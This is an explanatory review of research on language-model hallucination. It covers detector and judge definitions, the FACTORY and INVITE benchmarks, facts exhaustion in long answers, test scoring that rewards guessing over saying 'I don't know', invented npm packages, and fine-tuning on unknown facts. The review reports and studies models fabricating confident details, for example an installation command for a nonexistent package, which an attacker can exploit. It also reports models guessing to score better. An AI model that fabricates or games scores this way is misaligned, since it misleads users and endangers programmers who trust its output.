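These false alarms inflate hallucination rates most for accurate models. Suppose that 10% of the entities extracted from an answer are invented and that the labelling model flags all of them. If it also flags 15.8% of the other 90%, the measured rate will be 24%, and more than half of the flagged entities will be correct. If half the entities are invented, the measured rate will be 58%, much closer to the true rate. Obeso and colleagues expect their test to be easier than real use, since text based on Wikipedia is easy to verify.

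Obeso and colleagues also count "Insufficient Information" as a hallucination, and they instruct the labelling model to choose that label for very specific or obscure claims it can't confirm. This can give equally accurate answers different hallucination rates. Suppose two answers each contain 20 entities, 15 of them correct. One is about a president, and a search confirms all 15, so the rate is 25%. The other is about a provincial judge, and a search confirms only nine because fewer people have written about the judge, so the rate is 55%.

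The same effect may partly explain why Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% on the most widely mentioned people to 16% on the least mentioned. ChatGPT surely had less information about obscure people, but their Wikipedia pages are probably also shorter, and a short page leaves more true statements without support. PerplexityAI's precision also fell, by half, even though it could search.

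A detector that flags details when in doubt may be acceptable to someone deciding which details to look up. But for estimating how often a model invents things, it is better to report unverifiable details separately. The checking method in *FactBench* (2024) uses more categories than supported and unsupported, and it correlated better with human judgements than the methods it was compared with.

### Unsupported, false or only vague

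In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much such definitions matter. They had three small open models each answer 300 questions that had short reference answers. One person labelled all 900 answers, and a second person independently labelled 300 of them. The two agreed on 90.3% of those 300.

The study compares two definitions of hallucination. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or if a specific, checkable detail is false. If the reference answer is "Paris", then "Paris, the capital of France" fails the faithfulness test because the reference doesn't mention a capital, but it passes the correctness test. "Paris, founded in 1887" fails both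 tests because the date is unsupported and false.

The human annotators judged the answers by factual correctness and looked up details when the reference was too short to check them against. Valjakka and colleagues then had language models label the same answers, with instructions based on one of the two definitions. The table combines the results for all three answering models. The human annotators labeled 44.6% of the answers as hallucinations.

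| Judge | Definition in the instructions | Answers called hallucinations | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 86.4% | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Correctness | 47.8% | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | Faithfulness | 71.2% | 255 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | Correctness | 43.7% | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 49.1% | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correctness | 44.1% | 54 | 58 |

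With GPT-5.4 as the judge, changing the definition almost halved the measured hallucination rate. Under the faithfulness instructions, judges had to flag every unsupported claim and use no outside knowledge, so GPT-5.4's extra flags were mostly consistent with the instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have applied them more loosely. Two developers who used the same prompt with different judges would therefore have reported very different rates.

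The researchers checked whether the longer correctness prompt helped only because it was more detailed. They wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the correctness prompt, and found that the improvement came from the definition. Methods that need less computation did worse than the best judges. ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that several detection studies use to label answers, missed 195 of the 401 hallucinations.

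Under the correctness prompt, a "wrong-but-vague" answer is not a hallucination. Suppose someone asks who built the Orrin lighthouse. "Thomas Vail" is a hallucination because it is a specific, false name. "An experienced engineer" fails to answer the question but contains no false detail, so the rule doesn't flag it. "I am not sure" is also acceptable. The judge prompt in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* puts vague answers in the same class as invented names, so it would give the first two answers the same label.

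The rule separates fabrication from unhelpfulness, so it is suitable for counting fabrications. But it also lets a model lower its hallucination rate by giving vaguer answers. The rate has the same weakness as precision and should be reported with a measure of how detailed the answers are.

The judges were less reliable on longer answers. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the human labels on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. No answer could exceed 128 tokens, roughly 100 words. These results may not hold for answers of several hundred words, but they give little reason to trust a single overall label for answers that long.

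### Human-verified questions and frontier models

Even a perfect checker gives a misleading result if the questions are faulty. In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found faulty questions in earlier test sets. LongFact includes "Who is Emilia Chico?", about a person with hardly any public information, and a question about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494. In the hard part of FactBench, 16% of the questions contain words such as "best" or "top" that ask for an opinion. The checker will find no evidence for many claims in the answers to such questions, so precision falls even though the questions aren't difficult in any useful sense.

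To build FACTORY, the researchers started from Wikipedia titles, retrieved passages about them from a large text collection, and had Llama models write questions. They removed questions the models could not answer from the passages and those the models answered with a precision of 60% or more. Then 39 people checked the remaining questions, spending about five minutes on each. Each question had to have a stable, factual answer in trustworthy public sources, make sense without further context, and not invite harmful content. The annotators rejected or edited about 20% of the questions, and 10,156 remained. One is about the challenges Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons as head coach of Cape Town City FC and how the team performed in league and cup competitions.

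The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick. In every prompt, they told the model to give as many specific details as possible. The models had no live web search, but each received the 20 most relevant passages from a fixed text collection. People judged 100 randomly chosen sentences per model on each test set, taking about 12 minutes per sentence.

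| Test set | Approximate precision, with retrieved passages |
|---|---|
| LongFact | Over 90% for most models |
| FactBench, hard part | 85% |
| FACTORY | 75% |
| FACTORY, hard part | 60% |

On the hard part of FACTORY, people could find no support online for about 40% of the claims in the models' answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports 40% as the models' precision on FACTORY, but in the original study this is the share of claims that are not factual. The researchers chose the 421 hard questions because some of the Claude and GPT models in the test reached only about 50% precision on them. That choice partly explains the low precision on the hard part, and it has less effect on the 75% precision on the full collection.

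The hard questions combine rare subjects with requests for particular details. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers broke 100 of the questions into general ones about each name mentioned, and had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer without retrieved passages. Precision was higher on the general questions but still low compared with other test sets. The models lacked basic knowledge of the subjects, and asking for specific details lowered precision further.

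*Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports VeriScore results for models that answered without search. DeepSeek V3 scored 75.0% on LongFact but only 22.3% on the hard part of FACTORY. DeepSeek R1, a related model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 65.3% and 14.8%. The retrieved passages probably explain much of the gap between these scores and the 60% in the FACTORY study. But the judges also differed, and an automatic checker marks an obscure fact as unsupported if it finds no evidence, even when a patient person could have confirmed it.

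All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which Valjakka and colleagues used as judges. The scores therefore show how the older models performed under particular conditions and are not estimates of current error rates. A newer model's score is comparable only if the model had the same access to search and the same instruction to give details, and if the checker treated unverifiable claims the same way.

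## Why does asking for more detail lead a model to fabricate?

The best controlled evidence comes from an experiment on answer length. Zhao and colleagues, who built the checker BAFE, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. In each request, they changed only the length they asked for, from about 100 words to about 500.

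As the requested length rose, precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5% on the biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% on the other subjects. A longer answer also contains more claims. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has almost five times as many supported claims as a 100-word one, and almost nine times as many unsupported ones.

Most of the loss in precision came early, and the 200-word biographies were already down to 92.2%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length and longer answers repeat the claims in shorter ones, precision was about 90% in the second hundred words and about 89% in the last three hundred. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues measured precision by sentence and found 97.1% in the first sentence of a biography, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% across all sentences after the first. The first sentence may just be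 unusually easy to get right, because a biography usually opens with the best-known facts about a person.

Studies disagree on whether longer answers contain more errors. Zhao and colleagues cite two that found more errors in the later parts of long answers, but also one by Zhou and colleagues (2024) that found no more hallucinations in longer descriptions. Both results are possible if errors depend on what information the extra words have to convey. An answer can grow by covering more things that the model knows well, and then its precision need not fall.

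### Running out of facts

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the drop in precision in biographies. One was that an early mistake leads to later ones. They changed facts in the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The changes lowered the precision of the first sentence by 14 points. But the precision of the second sentence fell by only half a point, and the text after the first sentence was slightly more precise than before (91.2% compared with 90.8%).

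They also looked at whether errors cluster in ordinary answers. An unsupported claim was slightly more likely to be followed by another, with a correlation of about 0.1, but claims further apart showed no significant link. The planted errors were mild, such as a wrong birthday, which gives a model little to elaborate on. A model that has invented an engineer can go on to make up a profession, a home town and a career for that person. The test therefore shows that small errors don't spread, but it is weaker evidence about large ones.

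The second explanation was that a model becomes less accurate when it has to take into account a lot of its own earlier text. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two parts. The first part covered the person's early life or personal life and ranged from 100 to 500 words. The second was always 200 words on the person's career, and they measured precision only for this part. It stayed between 92.2% and 92.8% regardless of the first part's length.

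The remaining explanation is facts exhaustion, in which a model first gives the facts it knows well and has to use less certain ones when these run out. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on a single topic, such as a person's early life, with 400 words divided equally between two topics. They combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics equally. Staying on one topic lowered precision by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For early life and career, for example, precision was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. The answers were equally long, so total length can't explain the difference.

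The same figures suggest that narrowing a topic can lower precision more than lengthening an answer does. General biographies of 500 words had a precision of 90.5%, compared with 82.5% for 400-word answers covering only early life or only personal life. Zhao and colleagues didn't design the experiment for this comparison, and the prompts differed in wording. But the result fits the practice of developers who choose narrow subjects when they want answers with many fabrications.

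A model's precision can fall as it gives more detail, even if its knowledge stays the same. Suppose a model could give ten details about a lighthouse, and their probabilities of being correct are 0.98, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If it gives only the first three, it will get 2.83 right on average, for a precision of 94%. If it gives all ten, it will get 6.33 right on average, but precision will be only 63%. The longer answer contains more than twice as many correct details, but it also contains 3.67 wrong ones on average, compared with 0.17 in the shorter answer. The last five details add two correct statements and three false ones on average.

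GPT-4o's precision fell far less than in this example. Either it still had plenty of reliable facts about most of the people, or it filled some of the space with vague statements that were unlikely to be wrong. For example, its 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru includes a sentence on his commitment to justice and fairness.

A model that runs out of facts could also repeat itself instead of fabricating. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, describe repetition and fabrication as two responses to the same uncertainty. In Pythia, a family of older open models, they found that larger models produced more correct facts than smaller ones, but also more hallucinations and fewer repetitions. It is harder to notice that a model has run out of facts when it invents plausible ones than when it repeats itself.

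### Errors on facts that a model knows

Facts exhaustion doesn't account for every error in a long answer. In its 100-word biography of Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he was Chief Justice of the High Court of Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrote that he became Chief Justice in 2009, which Zhao and colleagues list as an error. A lack of stored information is a poor explanation for this mistake, because the model gave a different date in the shorter biography.

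Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, studied such errors in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found trivia questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then put the same questions in other, harmless prompts and collected the wrong answers. To check that the model had the knowledge, they adjusted its internal activations in a direction meant to make answers more accurate. This removed up to 22% of the errors on facts the model appeared to know, but less than 8% of the errors on facts it appeared not to know.

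Simhi and colleagues put the frequency of high-certainty errors on known facts at 9% to 43%. The questions had short answers, so the results can't show how often this happens in long ones. But they do show that a model's evidence for a wrong detail isn't always weak, contrary to what the ten-detail calculation assumes.

### Length and detail

Zhao and colleagues tested one model, and they varied length rather than detail. A model can reach 500 words with general statements, like the one about Kakru's commitment to justice, but such statements don't satisfy a request for names, dates and numbers. The instruction to give details might therefore lower precision more than a request for a longer answer does.

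No published experiment seems to have measured this effect by giving a model the same questions with and without an instruction to give as many details as possible. FACTORY came close by replacing specific questions with general ones, but that changes the question itself. A good test would also have to compare answers of equal length, because the instruction makes answers longer.

Some researchers who work with images assume that such prompts cause fabrication. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026) describes a prompt that demands tiny background objects, exact counts and specific colour codes, and forbids the model to answer "unclear" or "unknown". The researchers wrote it because ordinary image descriptions were too short and cautious to contain many hallucinations. The prompt in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) asks for "bold inferences" about blurred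 or hidden details, to induce hallucinations for an experiment. Both teams used the prompts to collect errors, not to measure how many the prompts cause. Both prompts also forbid the model to admit uncertainty, unlike the detail instruction from LongFact.

A more controlled experiment on images suggests that the form of a demand matters. For *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated 600 images, such as a clock without hands, that each lack the one thing the prompt asks about, so any specific answer is a fabrication. They gave three open models five versions of each request, ranging from a neutral question, through a demand for an answer in a set format, to a hostile command that prohibits refusal.

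All three models fabricated less at some of the higher levels of pressure, though this did not hold for all of them at the highest level. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, an access card with illegible text, the model at first admitted that it could not read the card. It fabricated most when told to use a fixed format, supplying a complete card number, and then refused the hostile command. The researchers suggest that safety training has taught models to refuse abusive requests, but not polite ones with a blank to fill in. A list of names, numbers and dates to include is closer to the polite kind.

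Specific wording in a question can also reduce fabrication. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, found that models hallucinated less when questions used more formal and specific language, and when the prompt described the task more fully. Both changes give the model more information about what the user wants. Asking for more detail gives it no information about the subject and only increases the number of facts it has to supply. "When did Nokia announce the 3510 phone?" is a specific question, but it can be answered with one date.

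### Why a model guesses instead of stopping

Running out of facts explains why later details are less reliable, but not why a model gives them. A model with good evidence for only three details could state those and say it doesn't know any others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the tendency to guess to two stages of a model's development.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Many facts follow patterns that the model can learn, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name or career, so a model that hasn't seen the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

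They prove that errors on such facts are unavoidable for a model that matches its training text well. Their result depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many others that don't appear at all. For facts without a pattern, with N training examples, the error rate is, with a probability of at least 99%,

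error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts that appear once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text. For birthdays, E is 364. If 20% of birthdays appear once, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

This theorem is about models that have only gone through pretraining. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never make an error, but it would imitate the training text poorly. The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates with real data. The theorem applies to requests for detail because they ask for many facts that a model can't work out from a pattern, such as exact dates and the names of minor figures.

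Developers could teach a model to abstain during the training that follows pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being correct therefore scores better on average than abstaining. The rule also favours exact guesses. In their example, a test-taker who is unsure of a date writes "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn", which is more likely to be true but might not earn the point.

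"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

Their proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the tester chooses. The expected score of a guess is then

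p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. If the threshold is 0.5, an error costs one point. At 0.75 it costs three points (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three), and at 0.9 it costs nine.

Applying the rule separately to each of the ten details about the lighthouse gives a model a reason to stop at a particular point in the list.

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Details worth giving | Correct on average | Precision |
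|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 6.33 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4.93 | 82% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 3.63 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 1.93 | 97% |

As with the earlier answers about the lighthouse, the best row depends on what the reader needs. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the prompt. Otherwise, a model has to trade accuracy against errors with no indication of which matters more.

### Objections to the incentive argument

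The argument is clearest for questions with one short answer, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to apply to biographies and other open-ended requests. They suggest counting a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they note that considering the number of errors would be more natural. This is the all-or-nothing rule from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, and it discourages doubtful extra details. But a request for detail still rewards guessing when the grader expects a particular detail and gives no credit to an answer that omits it.

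Showing that guessing is the best strategy on a test also doesn't prove that tests made models guess. Developers of different models face much the same tests, yet their models differ greatly in how often they abstain. On the short questions in HalluLens, the small Llama model refused most of the time, while GPT-4o hardly ever did. The developers of Llama 3.1 and of Google's Gemma 2 have both described training their models to decline questions they can't answer. Developers can evidently teach models to abstain, even though common tests may discourage it.

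A penalty works only if the model can act on its own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, can partly do this. When given no threshold, the model tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%. It abstained more often when the researchers told it to use a higher threshold. But it gave its own confidence too little weight, so a rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only 0.66 points in the threshold.

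The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found are a harder problem. If a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a false date, a threshold of 0.9 won't keep the date out of the answer. Penalties can remove the low-probability guesses that the incentive argument is about, but not errors to which the model assigns a high probability.

Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards a guess.

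### Questions that presuppose an answer

A question can also ask for a detail that doesn't exist, because its premise is false. "When did Edmund Blampied marry Pamela Lincoln?" asks only for a date, and any date in reply accepts that the two were married. The model could reject the marriage with a simple no if the question were "Did Edmund Blampied marry Pamela Lincoln?" When asked for the date, it has to correct the premise instead of giving the kind of answer requested.

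Ramakrishna, Gupta and colleagues (2023) generated such questions automatically in *INVITE*. They took true facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and replaced a name in each with another of the same kind. They also used impossible dates, such as March 32nd, and years in the future. They then gave 100 of the questions to six models and checked the answers by hand.

The four small open models each made false statements in response to 81% to 88% of the questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so for 17% and GPT-4 for 6%. When asked about Blampied, GPT-4 gave the year of the marriage as 1920. One of the small models, asked when Michael Stephenson wrote *Northern Touch*, described a novel from 2007, placed it in a trilogy, named the second volume and added an Irish setting. The question asked for only one date, but its false premise led to a whole paragraph of details.

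These models are now old, and 100 questions are too few for an exact rate, since GPT-4's 6% is six answers. Newer evidence from programming shows that whether better models have largely solved the problem, as these results might suggest, depends on the kind of premise.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests, most of them impossible to fulfil as stated, and gave them to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Some requests asked for algorithms that mathematicians have proved impossible. Others named software that does not exist, including packages supposedly on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The correct response was usually to point out the problem. The models produced code with invented elements or false claims in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. In the rest, they gave a sound answer without refusing, for instance by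 correcting a misspelled name.

When a request named a nonexistent npm package, the models fabricated 94% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, was asked to use "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that was never published, and supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3 attributed an invented package to Microsoft. Such fabrications are a security risk because an attacker can register an invented name and wait for programmers to install it. Two-thirds of all fabrications in the study came with no warning that anything might be wrong.

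The 94% figure comes from only 12 requests, each given to all 17 models, and the study did not include the leading closed models. Still, in the same study, the models fabricated just 14% of the time when the name was a misspelling of a real package. They apparently checked a name only if it looked wrong.

The models weren't just unwilling to refuse. Dasu and colleagues also wrote 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled, and the models mistakenly refused only once in 1,547 responses. If they had refused at random or out of general caution, they would have made this mistake far more often.

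Model size helped much more with impossible tasks than with invented names. For theoretical impossibilities, the fabrication rate fell from 84% among the smallest models to 32% among those with at least 80 billion parameters. For plausible things that don't exist, it fell only from 88% to 61%. This may also explain why GPT-4 did so well on *INVITE*. A model with good information about two real people can detect that they don't belong together. A package that was never published presents no such conflict, so the model would have to detect that its information is missing.

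Wording also affected the results. Requests framed as work on internal documentation led to fabrication in 64% of cases, about 21 percentage points more than casual questions or questions from learners. The likely range for this difference is 8 to 34 points, and each request appeared in only one framing, but the order stayed the same when Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of request. An instruction to write documentation takes for granted that the package exists, so it leaves a little less room for doubt than a question does.

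An instruction to give more detail can add assumptions to a question. A user who asks what Bellevue Hospital Center is assumes only that the hospital exists. A request to include as many numbers and events as possible suggests that there are many to report and that the model knows them. If the model has run out of facts, an honest answer has to disappoint the user, as it does when the user asks about a package that doesn't exist.

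Asking for less detail doesn't fully solve this problem. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) presents the first results of Phare, a test from Giskard, a French company that sells AI testing. When Giskard's researchers told models to answer briefly, most became less reliable. The news site DIGIT quotes the researchers as reporting a drop of up to 20% in resistance to hallucination. According to ITdaily's *Short answers increase risk of AI hallucinations*, Giskard says this happens because corrections take space. A model can accept a false premise in a few words, but it usually has to explain what is wrong to reject one.

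This result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result because their subjects were real. A short biography of a real person can consist of the best-known facts, but a short reply to a question with a false premise may leave no room to correct the premise.

### Familiar names

The contrast between misspelled and invented package names raises the question of how a model decides whether it knows something. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this question in two versions of Gemma 2 and in Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, or features, only a few of which are active at once.

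Researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classified a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active almost only for one group. In Gemma 2, one feature responded to names such as LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another to names such as Wilson Brown, an invented player, and "Turquoise Submarine". The second feature also responded to "Michael Joordan", so a misspelling can make a famous name look unknown.

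To find out whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers changed their strength while the model was answering. They did this by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

where α sets the size of the change. They asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, it refused almost all of them, and with the same change it also refused a question about a famous player. When they prevented the model from using this feature, refusals became much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it did make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to describe.

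These results are causal evidence, since changing the features changed the answers. But the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama, and all three models are small by current standards. Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. The unknown-name feature weakens the process that normally retrieves facts about a name and carries them to where the model writes the answer.

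Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions by default when it isn't sure of the answer, as Sify's *AI Hallucinations Are a Lie* reports. Features for known names switch this default off. The researchers suggest that many hallucinations happen when these features switch it off by mistake, because the model recognises a name but doesn't have the fact needed to answer the question.

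This would help to explain why requests for detail about familiar subjects are risky. A model may recognise Bellevue Hospital and have good information about what it is, but none about who worked in its psychiatric department in a particular decade. If recognising the name is enough to stop the model from refusing, it will answer a question about the staff as readily as one about what the hospital is.

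But the experiments don't test this case directly. Ferrando and colleagues discarded the names between their two groups, where a model could recall some facts but not others. A request for as many details as possible probably turns most subjects into such a case, because a model can recall only part of the history of even a well-known hospital.

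## What does fine-tuning on detailed answers teach a model?

Suppose a developer's training data pair the question "When was the Orrin lighthouse built?" with the correct answer, 1871, but the model has no information about the lighthouse. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still raises the probability of "1871". The developer wants the model to learn this date, but the model may learn more generally to answer any question about an unknown building with a plausible year. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and several other researchers suggested between 2021 and 2023 that this causes hallucinations. Their idea, which can be called the mismatch hypothesis, implies that even entirely true answers can teach a model to fabricate when they contain facts the model doesn't have.

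Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the hypothesis on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used questions with one short answer, such as where a place is. To find out which answers the model could already give, they prompted it with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 170 responses to each question. They called a fact unknown if all 170 responses were wrong, as happened for 36% of the questions. For another 24%, the model's most likely answer was correct with all ten sets.

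They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on separate questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones made almost no difference. The harm appeared when training continued for 50 passes, until the model reproduced every answer. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern in a formula:

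accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them lowers the predicted accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy with such a training set fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

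The model also lost facts. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, it answered only 55.8% of the best-known test questions correctly, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. Accuracy fell even on types of question absent from the training data. Learning the locations of unfamiliar places, for example, could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without knowledge.

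Stopping training early or removing unknown facts avoids most of the harm, but keeping only the best-known facts isn't ideal. Training on facts that the model recalled only some of the time gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for training on the best-known facts.

### Learning what to guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at what a model does when it has no answer. During training, a model can't connect an unfamiliar question to any stored fact, but it can still reduce its average error by learning what the answers to such questions usually look like. Its best "blind guess" is the distribution P that minimises

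Σ loss(P, answer i)

summed over all the unfamiliar training examples. In SFT, this is just the distribution of the answers themselves. If the answers to unfamiliar questions about lighthouses are mostly dates from the nineteenth century, the model learns to supply a date from the nineteenth century.

Kang and colleagues checked this with multiple-choice questions. They trained one copy of Llama 2 7B on a set whose correct answers were spread evenly over options A to D, and another on a set where the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions about familiar subjects, both models favoured the right answer. As the subjects became less familiar, the first model moved towards choosing all four options equally often, while the second moved towards B and C.

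In another experiment, three models were trained on trivia questions. The first was trained to give the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third had just as many "I don't know" targets, but on randomly chosen questions, and its replies didn't vary with familiarity. To teach a model to abstain at the right time, the refusals therefore have to be attached to questions it can't answer.

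Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern in long answers when they trained a model on existing summaries of films and books. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, the model made up a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. Its answers about unfamiliar titles were about as detailed as those about familiar ones, but more of the details were false.

### Guessing or forgetting

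In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the loss of accuracy in newer open models but explained it differently. They trained models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they didn't, then tested them on other facts they had known before training. A Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters peaked at 93% accuracy on these other facts, then lost about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed high.

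Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names assembled from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were realistic, but by no more than four when they were codes. This suggests that the model hadn't simply learned to guess, because then the names shouldn't have mattered.

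| Invented names | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They conclude that the main cause is interference. A model represents similar names in similar ways, so an update that places Bergadena in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan slightly towards Greece. Training on a million facts about codes did little damage, which suggests that the model isn't running out of storage.

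This is good evidence about forgetting but weaker evidence against learned guessing. Kaplan and colleagues counted errors only on questions the model could answer before training, whereas Kang and colleagues also looked at questions it couldn't answer. A model could keep all its old facts and still learn to guess about unfamiliar subjects, and the accuracy scores in the table would not show it. Random codes also look so unlike place names that a model might learn to guess about codes without learning to guess about names. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are not mutually exclusive.

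They reduce forgetting with self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one pass, save a copy, and then train on all the facts while penalising the model for output probabilities that differ from the copy's. This cut the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to two, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. If a developer doesn't need the model to learn new facts, updating only its attention layers also limits forgetting. A model trained this way learned just 1% of the unknown facts but kept 93.1% accuracy on the old ones.

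Both methods also helped with Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers. Ordinary SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for updating only the attention layers. General instruction data can therefore cause this harm too, not only data sets made of isolated facts.

### Training on the model's own answers

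A developer can avoid training a model on most facts it doesn't know by having it write its own training answers. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared such answers with more accurate ones. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. They then trained a model on each set and tested both models, without documents, on 183 other people.

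| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Original, with documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on answers from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on answers with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, more precise answers from memory preferred | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, answers with documents preferred to answers from memory | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

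The answers written with documents were much more precise, but training on them made the model less precise, slightly with SFT and greatly with DPO. A plausible reason is that DPO reinforces whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the others, which here was largely facts the model didn't have. The model could learn to include as much detail without having the documents that the detail came from.

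The full FLAME method first uses a model to classify whether each instruction needs a factual answer. For example, a request for a brief history of coffee does, but one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon doesn't. For factual instructions, the training targets are answers the original model writes after seeing five similar examples. For the rest, they are answers written by people.

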